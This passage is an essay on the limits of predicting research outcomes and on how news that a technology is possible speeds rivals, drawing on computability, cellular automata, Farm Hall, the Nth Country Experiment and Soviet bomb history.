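A time limit removes the undecidability. Anyone can find out whether a program will open the safe within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always be right and always be much faster than running the program. For any checker, he builds a program that computes the checker's answer about that same program and then does the opposite. If the checker answers early enough to leave the program time to do this, the answer is wrong, so a checker that is always right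 must use essentially the whole time limit on that program. In his simulations, a checker that ran programs for half the allotted time was wrong about the program built to defeat it at every time limit he tried. Similarly, a checker that is always right about programs using a certain amount of memory needs roughly that much memory itself.

The equivalent in research would be a review panel that did the whole project to review it. Running a suspicious program to judge it is acceptable because a gatekeeper can do so in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks the forbidden act. A sealed laboratory gives research the same protection when the danger is that something might escape, but not when the danger is what the people inside learn.

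These worst cases seem to be rare among programs that weren't designed to cause trouble. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were dangerous. Among the longest programs, watching for 8 steps missed 30.2% of the dangerous ones, watching for 16 missed 2.9%, and watching for 32 missed 0.2%. In the whole sample, he found no dangerous program that watching for 128 steps would have missed. He excluded programs that his methods could not classify, which may have removed some of the hardest cases, and random programs are not much like research proposals. Still, the experiment is good evidence against treating the worst case as normal.

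### Rule 30

Pérez-Acle wrote his most computationally demanding programs to defeat a particular checker. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued that many natural processes take just as much computation to predict, although nobody designed them to. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome, such as its state after a million steps, is to run every step.

Wolfram's best-known example is Rule 30, a cellular automaton, which is a row of black or white cells that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Under Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour was black becomes black only if the cell itself and its right neighbour were both white. If the left neighbour was white, the cell becomes black if it or its right neighbour was black. With 1 for black and 0 for white, a single black cell grows into 111, then 11001, then 1101111. The middle cell's values begin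 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and continue with no obvious pattern.

An astronomer can calculate where a planet will be on a given date by putting the date into a formula, without tracing every day in between. Nobody has offered such a formula for the middle column of Rule 30, though that doesn't prove that none exists. Wolfram hypothesized that most such automata are irreducible, based on numerical experiments.

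If a line of research were irreducible, an evaluator could learn its exact result only by doing the research or running an equally long simulation. Some research may be like that, such as a study of how a complicated system develops over many generations. But much research is a search for something, and a good idea can end a search early. Nobody has shown that research in general is irreducible, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

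### Predicting the coarse features

It may be possible to predict a rough description of an outcome even when there is no shortcut to the exact one. *Prediction* (2010), a review of forecasting methods, gives the example of the air in an office. Each of the roughly 10²⁵ molecules becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but physicists can predict the behaviour of the air as a whole well.

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this idea on Wolfram's automata. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a simplified value, and looked for a new rule that would predict how those values change. For every possible starting row, running the original automaton and then simplifying the result had to give the same answer as simplifying first and then running the new rule.

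Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its row into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow Rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Large black areas therefore shrink from the edges until they disappear, which anyone can predict without following the apparently random detail.

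Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse description of this kind for 240 of the 256 simplest automata. The 16 exceptions include Rule 30, so their reply does not cover Wolfram's best-known example. They did not know whether they had failed on these 16 for lack of computing power or for a deeper reason.

The successes include Rule 110, the only one of the 256 rules that, to their knowledge, had been proved irreducible. It can carry out any computation a computer can. In one of their coarse descriptions, a block of five cells counts as 1 if it reads 01010 and as 0 otherwise, and after the first step every block is 0 forever. They rightly call this prediction trivial. The review *Prediction* goes too far when it cites their work as making the automaton "relatively simple and predictable".

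But a trivial prediction can be what an evaluator wants. Suppose 01010 were the one dangerous pattern. Seven cells determine the next state of five, so there are only 128 possible predecessors to check, and none produces 01010. An evaluator could rule out the danger at every future step without running the automaton, even though its exact future is irreducible. In their follow-up, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2005), Israeli and Goldenfeld ask whether an undecidable system can have a decidable coarse description. Rule 110 is an example of one that does.

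The evaluator was lucky here because Rule 110 cannot produce the harmful pattern. For a pattern that it can produce, determining whether the pattern will ever appear from a particular starting row may be as hard as the halting problem. Which coarse questions are easy to answer depends on the automaton, and those may not be the questions that matter for safety.

A coarse description can also be accurate and leave out the danger. Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish details that affect long-run behaviour from details that don't, and their method can discard either. Two starting rows may look identical at the coarse level while their hidden differences spread without limit. Similarly, a reviewer may correctly predict that a project will produce a slightly altered microbe, but learn little about the risk if the danger depends on which alteration it is.

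### Checking a finished answer

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. A lock with 20 two-way switches has 1,048,576 possible settings, but anyone can test a proposed setting in one try. Similarly, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from their product may take years. An evaluator can assess a finished result of this kind without repeating the work that produced it.

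This is the best case for a reviewer, because the hard part is over and checking the answer adds little exposure. It doesn't prevent the idea from being produced, since somebody has to find the answer before anyone can check it. Easy checking also helps a thief, who can immediately confirm that a stolen answer is genuine.

Many results take a lot of work to check. Checking Szilard's claim would have meant surveying the elements. Checking an experimental result may take another experiment of about the same size.

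Checking possible answers also gives little evidence about whether a correct one exists. Someone who has tried a thousand settings of the lock without success still has more than 99.9% of them left to test.

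## What does a rival learn from the news that something is possible?

Someone who has searched for years without success cannot tell whether the solution is hard to find or does not exist. They can learn that it exists from news that someone else has found it, even if the news gives no hint of the method. The Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope* includes a 1610 passage in which Galileo describes this effect. He had heard that someone from Flanders had built a spyglass. When a letter from Paris confirmed the report, he began working out how to make one, starting from the theory of refraction, and soon succeeded.

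Galileo may have known more than the bare fact that a telescope was possible. According to *Telescope*, from the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, a newsletter ended attempts to keep the instrument secret, and within a few months people were selling copies in several European cities. The newsletter called the instrument "glasses", so a reader could guess that it contained lenses. News that something is possible often comes with such a clue, which makes it hard to measure the effect of the bare fact.

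### How the news helps a searcher

If several laboratories are trying to make a new material and one of them shows a sample, the others learn that at least one method works, so they have more reason to expect their own work to succeed. Researchers who were about to give up keep going, and people who had thought the problem hopeless start working on it.

The sample also helps them decide where to look. If someone had an argument that the material could not exist, the argument must contain a mistake worth finding. If a laboratory knew of four possible methods and had ruled out three, then before the news the fourth might have failed too. Now the laboratory knows that the fourth works, one of the three was wrongly ruled out, or there is a method it hasn't thought of.

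Funding also becomes easier to get, because the people who pay for research often cannot judge the science, and a rival's success gives them a reason to pay that doesn't depend on judging it.

The news can also discourage people. A firm may stop developing a product when it learns that a competitor has already patented it. But a government that learns a rival has built a weapon is more likely to want one of its own than to give up.

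### When to give up

A simple model illustrates how large these effects can be. A searcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a solution exists. If it does, he finds it at a rate of 0.5 a year, which means two years' work on average, though it could take under a month or more than five years. Success is worth 100 and a year's work costs 5.

At the start, he expects searching to bring in 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 a year. That is more than it costs, so he begins. But every month without success makes him less confident that there is anything to find. After t years of failure, his belief that a solution exists is

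0.2e^(−0.5t) / (0.2e^(−0.5t) + 0.8)

where e^(−0.5t) is the chance of failing for that long even though a solution exists. He should stop when his belief has fallen to 10%, because searching then brings in 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 a year, which is exactly what it costs. He reaches that point after about 1.6 years. If a solution does exist, there is a 44% chance that he has not found it by then.

A more sceptical searcher, who starts with an 8% belief that a solution exists, expects a return of only 4 a year and never begins. If either searcher learns that a solution exists, his expected return rises to 50 a year and stays there no matter how long he fails, so he searches until he finds it.

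| Starting belief | Highest yearly cost worth paying at the start | Gives up after | Chance of missing a solution that exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 4 | never starts | 100% |
| 20% | 10 | 1.6 years | 44% |
| 50% | 25 | 4.4 years | 11% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 10.3 years | 0.6% |
| Certain | 50 | never | 0% |

The news is most valuable to people who doubted the idea was possible. For the searcher who was 20% sure, it raises the net value of the whole search from about 3.5 to 90. Someone who was already 95% sure would have acted almost the same without it.

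Extra searchers add to the effect. If the news draws in four more groups that are equally able and work independently, the first success comes after about five months on average instead of two years. Real groups often try the same things and get stuck in the same places, so the gain would probably be smaller.

The model keeps the success rate at 0.5, as if the news contained no clue to the method. It also treats whether a solution exists as a single question. An expensive technology raises at least two questions, whether the laws of nature allow it and whether anyone can afford to build it.

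### The great disclosure

The physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, in *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), argued that the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 was itself "the great disclosure". Before the American project began in 1940, scientists around the world knew the basic principles, including that a chain reaction might be explosive. They did not know whether anyone could use them to build a bomb of practical military value. Once they knew this was possible, Smyth thought, any great industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually build one.

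Smyth thought it was impossible to estimate how much American publications or spies had helped other countries' bomb programmes. He judged, without measurements, that neither had probably mattered much compared with the basic principles and the certainty that success was possible. He had a personal interest in that conclusion because he had written the official account of the project, whose release President Truman approved that same August. His report would have had less to give away if Hiroshima had already shown other countries that a bomb could be built.

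Part of his argument doesn't depend on that judgement. A government can try to keep the blueprint for a new weapon secret for decades, but using the weapon to destroy a city reveals that it works.

### Farm Hall

Ten German scientists heard the news from Hiroshima while British intelligence was secretly recording them. The Allies had held them since July at Farm Hall, an English country house, to learn about Germany's wartime uranium research. They included Otto Hahn, whose discovery of fission had made that research possible, and Werner Heisenberg, its most influential scientist.

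*Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) reports that the ten German scientists held at Farm Hall believed they were far ahead of the Allies. Several had thought a bomb possible in principle, but not soon. In the *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (German History in Documents and Images), Hahn says he had expected a bomb to take another twenty years. The physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker recalls that they were all convinced nobody could finish one during the war.

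Heisenberg's earlier opinion of the American effort is harder to establish. On the evening of 6 August he recalled that about a year earlier a Foreign Office contact had asked him whether the Americans could drop a uranium bomb on Dresden, and that he had answered no "with complete conviction". The next day he recalled telling an SS official in July 1944 that an American bomb was absolutely possible.

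Hahn told the others at dinner that the BBC had announced an atomic bomb. Heisenberg asked whether the report had included the word "uranium". It had not, and he concluded that the bomb had nothing to do with atoms. The first report did little to change his mind because he could still explain it away, suggesting that some American amateur had fooled the authorities. At nine o'clock they listened to the official announcement and realized that the news was true.

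They were soon discussing how the Americans had done it. The chemist Paul Harteck suggested the Americans had run a known laboratory method on an enormous scale. Heisenberg agreed this would work, and added that the project seemed to have employed 180,000 people. As with the telescope, the news included a clue, since the size of the workforce suggested methods the Germans had considered too large to attempt.

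Much of the conversation was about money and nerve. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating uranium, admired the Americans for risking so many millions. He thought that if Germany had spent ten billion marks on a bomb and failed, all its physicists would have had their heads cut off. The searcher in the model loses only his costs when he fails, but a scientist who fears for his life needs to be much surer before he asks for the money, so certainty is worth more to him.

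Later that evening Hahn asked Heisenberg in private how much material a bomb would need. Heisenberg gave a guess but admitted, "quite honestly I have never worked it out", because he had never believed that anyone could obtain the material pure enough. The news removed that reason. His attempt at the calculation that night contained an arithmetical error and, as Bernstein and Cassidy explain, was irrelevant to how a bomb works. On 14 August, eight days later, he gave his colleagues a lecture that outlined a proper calculation.

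### What had Heisenberg known?

How much Heisenberg learned from the news depends on what he already knew, which people have disputed for decades. The journalist Thomas Powers argued in 1993 that Heisenberg had deliberately killed the German project. If Heisenberg had understood the bomb all along and concealed his understanding, he learned no physics that week. Bernstein and Cassidy call it absurd to think he was still hiding his knowledge from Hahn after Hiroshima.

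The historian Paul Lawrence Rose took nearly the opposite view in 1998, arguing that Heisenberg had misunderstood the problem throughout the war. If so, the news prompted Heisenberg to discover an astonishing amount in a week. In *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, Meyer and Schwarz (2015) reply that Rose misread Heisenberg's report to the German army from the winter of 1939–40. They accept that Heisenberg never developed a theory of the bomb during the war, but show that he could have derived one from that report. They also suggest that he used a crude method on 6 August because Hahn, a chemist, would find it easier to follow. That would explain why Heisenberg kept his explanation simple better than it would explain why his answer was wrong.

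McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, found that the formula in the lecture was one Heisenberg had derived for a reactor in 1939, and concluded that he had recalled it from memory. On this account, Heisenberg had the mathematics for almost six years without applying it to a bomb. That fits his admission to Hahn and the conclusion of the physicist Hans Bethe (2000), in *The German Uranium Project*, that Heisenberg had not worked on atomic bombs during the war.

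Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, had worked out the essentials of the calculation in the spring of 1940, five years before Hiroshima, apparently in a few days and without anyone else's success to encourage them. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, think that German physicists were capable of the same work but never did it. Frisch and Peierls had thought the calculation worth doing, and the news of Hiroshima apparently persuaded Heisenberg that it was.

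Even so, the bare fact cannot explain all of his progress. He also had newspapers from 7 August onwards, which the internees read eagerly, as well as colleagues to talk to and little else to do.

Popp and colleagues conclude that the Germans "neither tried nor failed" to produce a bomb. They disagree with the historian Mark Walker, who thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. In the model's terms, Walker thinks the scientists searched on a small budget, while Popp and colleagues think they never began searching. Earlier news from America might not have changed the outcome in either case. Popp and colleagues estimate that Germany's wartime nuclear research cost about 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. They think Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible only if a large, coordinated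 project had started by about mid-1940.

The transcripts cannot settle these arguments. *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (Physics Today, 2022) explains that the British reused the recording disks, transcribed only what they thought important, and kept most of it only in English translation. The speakers also had reasons to revise their past. Max von Laue, an internee who had never worked on the project, later described how the others developed a version of events in which they had not really wanted a bomb. Bagge helped publish a doctored version of his own diary. The most trustworthy remarks are therefore the ones that embarrassed the speaker, such as Heisenberg's admission that he had never done the calculation.

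The internees also considered how the news might help others. Weizsäcker pointed out that if the bomb was easy to make and the Allies knew it, the Allies must expect the Germans to find out how to make one too. Heisenberg thought that Soviet physicists such as Landau could do it. Weizsäcker and the physicist Karl Wirtz predicted that the Soviets would need at least ten years, but they did it in four.

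### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, analysts used "Nth country" to mean whichever country would next acquire nuclear weapons. The American government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, had a few outsiders try to design a bomb, to test whether such a country could do so without access to secrets. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the work from May 1964 to April 1967.

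The laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, the physicists had to produce a credible design for a weapon with a "militarily significant" explosive yield, using only published literature and unclassified technical help such as computing. The rules also required them to communicate only in writing with the committee supervising them, so that nobody could give anything away through facial expressions.

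The laboratory had planned for the work to take one year, but it took three. Dobson and Selden finished their draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years, and the experiment ended with a hypothetical test the following April. Only after their final briefing at Livermore did they learn that the weapon would have worked, with an explosion about the size of Hiroshima's.

The result is good evidence that a small team could design a weapon from public sources by the mid-1960s, but weaker evidence about a typical team. James Frank, the experienced weapon designer who edited the report, placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that any three physicists would have succeeded. They also never had to build anything. An appendix to the report estimated that a plant to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million, plus about $10 million a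 year to run.

The experiment cannot show how much of the participants' success came from knowing that a bomb was possible. They named two advantages over the scientists of the wartime project. They knew "that a bomb could be built", and they had a large technical literature published since 1945. Separating the effects of the two would have required a second team with the same literature but no knowledge of Hiroshima, and by 1964 nobody could have recruited one. The three participants also knew something about how the wartime designs had performed, which influenced their choice of approach. They reported possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the open literature.

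The extension from one year to three at least matches what the search model would predict. A sponsor who doubted that a solution existed might have stopped after the first year, but Livermore's managers knew that one did. Mathematics and computing may allow a cleaner test, because researchers in those fields can sometimes reveal that something is possible without revealing how. In 2026, for example, researchers proved that they had certain quantum circuits while keeping the circuits hidden.

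The laboratory could find out whether outsiders were able to design a bomb only by having them design one. It gave the physicists security clearances, because any weapon design they produced would be legally secret from the moment it existed. Frank told officials at the later briefings that the only unclassified facts about the experiment were that the team had used only unclassified sources and that it had succeeded.

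## How much did knowing the atomic bomb worked speed up other countries' programmes?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Four things helped: nuclear research that Soviet physicists had begun before the war, information from spies, the demonstration at Hiroshima that the bomb worked, and the priority Stalin gave the project afterwards. Historians have good records of all four, but the four acted together, so estimating what one contributed requires guessing what would have happened without it.

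### Soviet work before Hiroshima

Soviet physicists already had knowledge to build on in 1945. Two analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force, studied Soviet scientific journals in the Library of Congress. According to Time, they concluded that Soviet nuclear physics in 1939 and 1940 was as advanced as any other country's. They thought people should perhaps have been surprised that the Soviet bomb took so long.

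In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium, not tons. Peierls and Frisch had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. The Soviet calculation started from a paper that Peierls had openly published, and he later recalled wondering whether he should have published it. Germany invaded before Zeldovich and Khariton could publish their own work, and most Soviet nuclear research stopped.

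That October a spy in London sent Moscow the report of the MAUD Committee, a group of British physicists who had concluded that a bomb was possible within a few years. Nobody in Moscow acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that his British spies were feeding him disinformation. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who would lead the project, first saw the report in late 1942. He wrote that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet scientists had thought.

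Kurchatov therefore had expert opinion that a bomb would work almost three years before he had proof. That opinion was enough to start a project, but not a large one. Holloway estimates that about 1,000 people were working on it in early 1945, roughly as many as on the German project. In May, Kurchatov and Beria asked for another 400 people for Kurchatov's laboratory.

### From the first committee to the first test

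Most of these dates come from Holloway's interview. Those for the production reactor and the first plutonium metal come from the encyclopedia article *Soviet atomic bomb project*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1940 | The Soviet Academy of Sciences sets up a committee on uranium |
| June 1941 | Germany invades, and most nuclear research stops |
| October 1941 | The MAUD report reaches Moscow |
| 28 September 1942 | Stalin orders a project to find out whether a uranium bomb is possible |
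| Early 1943 | Kurchatov takes charge |
| End of 1944 | Beria takes over political responsibility, and work speeds up |
| June 1945 | The physicist Klaus Fuchs gives Soviet intelligence a description of the American plutonium bomb |
| 6 August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima |
| 20 August 1945 | Stalin creates a special committee on the bomb and a directorate to build the plants |
| January 1946 | Stalin tells Kurchatov to spare no expense |
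| Spring 1946 | A weapons laboratory opens under Khariton |
| December 1946 | The first experimental reactor starts |
| Mid-1948 | The first plutonium production reactor starts |
| Mid-1949 | Soviet chemists separate the first plutonium metal |
| 29 August 1949 | The first bomb explodes |

By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in some way, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

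The Soviet test in 1949 shocked American officials. According to The New York Review of Books, many Western politicians and military people in 1945 thought the Soviet Union was backward and would need many years to build a bomb. Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, found that American intelligence officers, scientists and political leaders had agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date, nearly four years after the actual test. But the test was two years behind the Soviet plan. Kurchatov had originally promised a bomb in 1947, and Beria had to write to Stalin to explain why they would miss the date.

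The gap between the forecast and the test is a poor measure of how much help the Soviets had. According to Houghton, American analysts had very little information from inside the Soviet Union and often extrapolated from the American and German projects. Kurchatov's date is no better as a baseline, since Holloway thinks he was too optimistic.

### What the spies saved

Holloway believes stolen secrets cut months or even years off the Soviet project, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). Kurchatov wrote that espionage had supplied "very important guidelines for our research". Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, estimate that Fuchs's information saved one or perhaps two years. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, cite the historian Michael Gordin's view that the first Soviet bomb owed much to espionage, but give no figure.

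Some of the most useful information was about what didn't work. In 1944 scientists at Los Alamos, the wartime American weapons laboratory, discovered that plutonium from reactors would not work in the simplest kind of bomb. They had to abandon a design they had counted on. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) describes a crisis in which Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had to be persuaded not to resign. Fuchs told the Soviets about the problem before they had any plutonium to test. He also described the replacement design, which Khariton and Kurchatov decided to copy because they were under pressure to finish quickly.

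The stolen design may have saved less time than one would expect. The first Soviet test came within months of the first plutonium metal, which suggests that the test date depended on plutonium production. Designing their own bomb would have delayed the test only if it had taken Soviet physicists longer than making the plutonium. Information that helped with reactors and chemistry probably saved more time, because that work was delaying the test.

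A shortage of uranium also held up the Soviet programme. In August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where they would get enough of it, and they located the large deposits in eastern Germany only in 1946. Khariton had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town in 1945. Kurchatov said this find saved a year in building the first Soviet reactor, which is as much as the lower estimate of the time saved by everything Fuchs supplied.

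These savings can't simply be added together. Getting uranium a year sooner doesn't speed up the programme if the reactor isn't ready, and a stolen report saves no time until someone acts on it, as with the MAUD report in 1941. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly.

### What Hiroshima added

Soviet leaders learned less from Hiroshima than the rest of the world did, because their agents had already reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July 1945, with an expected force of 5,000 tons of TNT. Three Soviet officials who were with Stalin at the Potsdam conference that month recalled that after President Truman mentioned a powerful new weapon, Stalin said the Soviet project would have to speed up. If they remembered correctly, he already wanted the project to move faster before Hiroshima was bombed.

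Still, Holloway thinks the bombing shocked the Soviets. The weapon was more destructive than they had expected, and he has seen no evidence that they knew of the plan to use it on Japan. Stalin signed the decree that created the special committee two weeks after the bombing.

A destroyed city was also harder to doubt than a spy's report. Soviet physicists had known for years that a bomb ought to work, but Beria, who controlled their resources, distrusted both his agents and his scientists and wanted something he could see. When Kurchatov's team started the experimental reactor, Beria asked how he could be sure that it was running. Shortly after the 1949 test, he asked a Soviet physicist who had watched American tests in the Pacific three years earlier whether the explosion had looked the same.

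Hiroshima proved that a bomb worked, but it also showed that a rival had one and was willing to use it. Either fact could explain the decree. A decision five years later about the hydrogen bomb helps to separate the two explanations.

### A commitment made without proof

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to set off fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, and can be far more powerful. In the summer of 1949 Soviet physicists recommended that Beria go ahead with one, but he was preoccupied with the coming atomic test and did nothing. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on an American hydrogen bomb, and the newspapers reported it at once. Beria immediately asked for draft decrees, and Stalin signed them before the end of February. In his covering letter, Beria admitted that the weapon would be difficult and expensive, but argued that the Soviet Union needed it because its enemy would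 have it.

Truman's announcement did not show that a hydrogen bomb was feasible, because nobody yet knew how to build one. Within months, as Hirsch and Mathews describe, calculations at Los Alamos ruled out the design the Americans had been counting on. Stalin committed to the weapon because the United States had, although the Americans did not know whether it would work.

This is good evidence that rivalry could have produced much of the response to Hiroshima even without proof that the bomb worked. It isn't conclusive, because by 1950 Soviet physicists had just built one bomb, which gave their leaders more reason to trust them with another. In 1945 those leaders were being asked to pay for a new industry in a devastated country, and proof that a bomb would work may have mattered more.

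### Who built a hydrogen bomb, and how fast

The United States exploded its first full hydrogen bomb, a test called Mike, on 1 November 1952. Every country that built one afterwards already knew that one had worked.

| Country | First fission test | First full hydrogen bomb test | Years between them | Years after Mike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 July 1945 | 1 November 1952 | 7.3 | |
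| Soviet Union | 29 August 1949 | 22 November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Britain | 3 October 1952 | 8 November 1957 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| China | 16 October 1964 | 17 June 1967 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| France | 13 February 1960 | 24 August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 |

The British date is for Britain's first test above one megaton, the equivalent of a million tons of TNT. Its tests earlier in 1957 had produced smaller explosions. The Soviet date is for the first Soviet bomb of the modern two-stage type. In August 1953 the Soviets had tested a less powerful design, the Sloika or "layer cake", which also used fusion.

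China and France both had clear news that an atomic bomb could work before their first fission tests. China then needed 2.7 years and France 8.5, so the news cannot explain the difference. France took longer than the United States had, although the Americans had no example to follow and spent years on a design that didn't work.

The intervals are a rough measure, because a country can start hydrogen bomb research before its first fission test or long after it. Even so, the French delay, whatever caused it, shows a limit to how much it helps to know that a hydrogen bomb can be built. Either French physicists were trying hard and still did not find a design quickly, or their government gave the work little priority, even though one would expect this knowledge to have its greatest effect on a government's commitment.

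Bethe blamed poor information. He told Hirsch and Mathews that the French had collected fallout from other countries' tests on the ground, which worked less well than collecting it from the air, and that the Americans had given them none. He said he could not explain China's speed.

### Did the Soviets read the secret in the fallout?

In his remark about France, Bethe assumed that fallout could reveal how a hydrogen bomb worked. Hirsch and Mathews argued that the Americans had given away the secret through fallout. Debris from the Mike test drifted around the world, and Bethe thought a competent group could have deduced the bomb's main principle from it. He also thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to do that and then build their own.

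American scientists learned from the fallout of the 1949 Soviet test what type of bomb it was, which is one reason Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime research, wanted to postpone the Mike test. British scientists told Bethe in 1960 that they had found the principle in debris from the 1955 Soviet test, which the Americans had shared with them. Bethe thought Britain had then needed about as long as the Soviets, but going by the dates, Britain took two years and the Soviets three. Hirsch and Mathews acknowledged that they did not know whether the Soviets had made any use of the fallout from Mike.

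Soviet documents released since then count heavily against the theory. *On the Properties of the Atomic Bombs Detonated on the Marshall Islands* (Kurchatov, Baranov and colleagues, 1955), a top-secret account of what they had learned from fallout, describes their work between March and June 1954 as the first comprehensive study of its kind in the Soviet Union. Soviet scientists had caught only a trace of fallout from Mike, in March 1953, months after the explosion. The first known Soviet record of the two-stage idea, a memo by Zeldovich and the physicist Andrei Sakharov, dates from January 1954, before that study began.

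The later samples, from American tests in the spring of 1954, were much better, but Kurchatov and his colleagues wrongly concluded from them that the American bombs were similar in design to the Sloika. They did not discover the American design even after flights of hundreds of thousands of kilometres to collect the evidence.

Wellerstein and Geist think that the Soviet designers arrived at the two-stage idea by trying to improve the Sloika. In November 1955 the officials who asked permission to test the new bomb still did not know whether the Americans used the same principle, though they thought it likely from the force of the American explosions. They had learned from those explosions that bombs of such force were possible, but little about how to build one.

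It is hard to say how much this news helped. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, thought that without Mike the Soviets would very probably have got their bomb much later. But in early 1953 Soviet officials did not know how powerful Mike was, or even whether it had been a hydrogen bomb. Holloway credits the much better understood tests of spring 1954 with prompting the Soviet breakthrough. Those tests came too late to prompt the memo of January 1954, though they may have persuaded people to drop the Sloika in favour of what the memo proposed.

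Espionage is the other possibility. In *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, De Geer (2018) recalls a 1996 conference where Vladimir Barkovsky, a former Soviet intelligence chief, said that Fuchs had given him one of the crucial ideas in March 1948, and showed sketches. If Barkovsky was right, Soviet physicists had the idea for almost six years before they used it. De Geer thinks that both countries had all the main ingredients for years without realizing it, because Edward Teller in America and Sakharov in the Soviet Union were each attached to an earlier design.

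The Soviet authorities also ran something close to an experiment on the value of stolen ideas. In 1948 they set up two groups to study the hydrogen bomb and gave Fuchs's information only to the one under Zeldovich. The other group, which included Sakharov, invented the Sloika without it. Los Alamos later had to abandon the American design that Fuchs had described in most detail.

### Skills that nobody wrote down

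Even a correct description leaves a lot of work to do. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that building a bomb depends on tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of it as knowledge that nobody has put into words or symbols, and perhaps nobody could. Early builders of the cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, often could not make one work from the published papers unless they hired somebody from the Berkeley laboratory that invented it.

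If bomb-making depends on skills of this kind, people can acquire them only by working with someone who has them or through trial and error. A country that steals a blueprint still has to repeat much of the original learning. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would be uninvented in an important though qualified sense. Governments could still reinvent them, but The Independent, reporting the argument, said this would be much harder than people commonly think.

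The history of Los Alamos supports the first part of this. In May 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced physicists and a similar number of younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Within three years it had a technical staff of about 3,000, mostly because tasks that looked simple on paper proved difficult in practice.

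Livermore, which the American government founded in 1952 as a second weapons laboratory, is a cleaner test because its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down. Dennis reports in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* that their first two bombs failed, one so badly that it left the test tower standing. However, the designers were trying new materials and designs, so they might have failed even with experienced help.

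Dennis also points out that the Soviet copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. This fits the argument about tacit knowledge, but the delay could be explained equally well by the Soviet Union's loss of more than 26 million people in the war and its lack of an assured supply of uranium.

Britain's experience fits poorly with the theory about tacit knowledge. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Fuchs returned from there to join the British programme. They had much more personal experience of making a bomb than the Soviets, who knew Fuchs's work only from his written reports, but Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union. Tacit knowledge may well have helped the British, but money and urgency evidently mattered more.

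Dennis accepts that unwritten skill matters and disputes only how much protection it gives. In his view, a country without it will fail more often at first, spend more and take longer, but will probably not have to give up. Skills also become routine. When biologists first used PCR, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands", but laboratories now buy a machine to do the work.

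Knowing that a goal is achievable helps a team get through this period of learning, for the same reason that it keeps the searcher in the earlier model from giving up. Livermore's designers knew that nuclear weapons worked, so after two failures they could look for the mistake in their own work.

### A rough estimate

Hiroshima probably had its largest effect on Stalin's decision to commit to building a bomb. In May 1945 the Soviet project's request was for 400 more people, and at that scale it could not have mined the uranium or built the reactors for a test in 1949. The work took four years once Stalin committed, and if he had committed a year later, the test would probably have come about a year later too. So Hiroshima sped up the Soviet bomb by roughly as long as Stalin would otherwise have waited.

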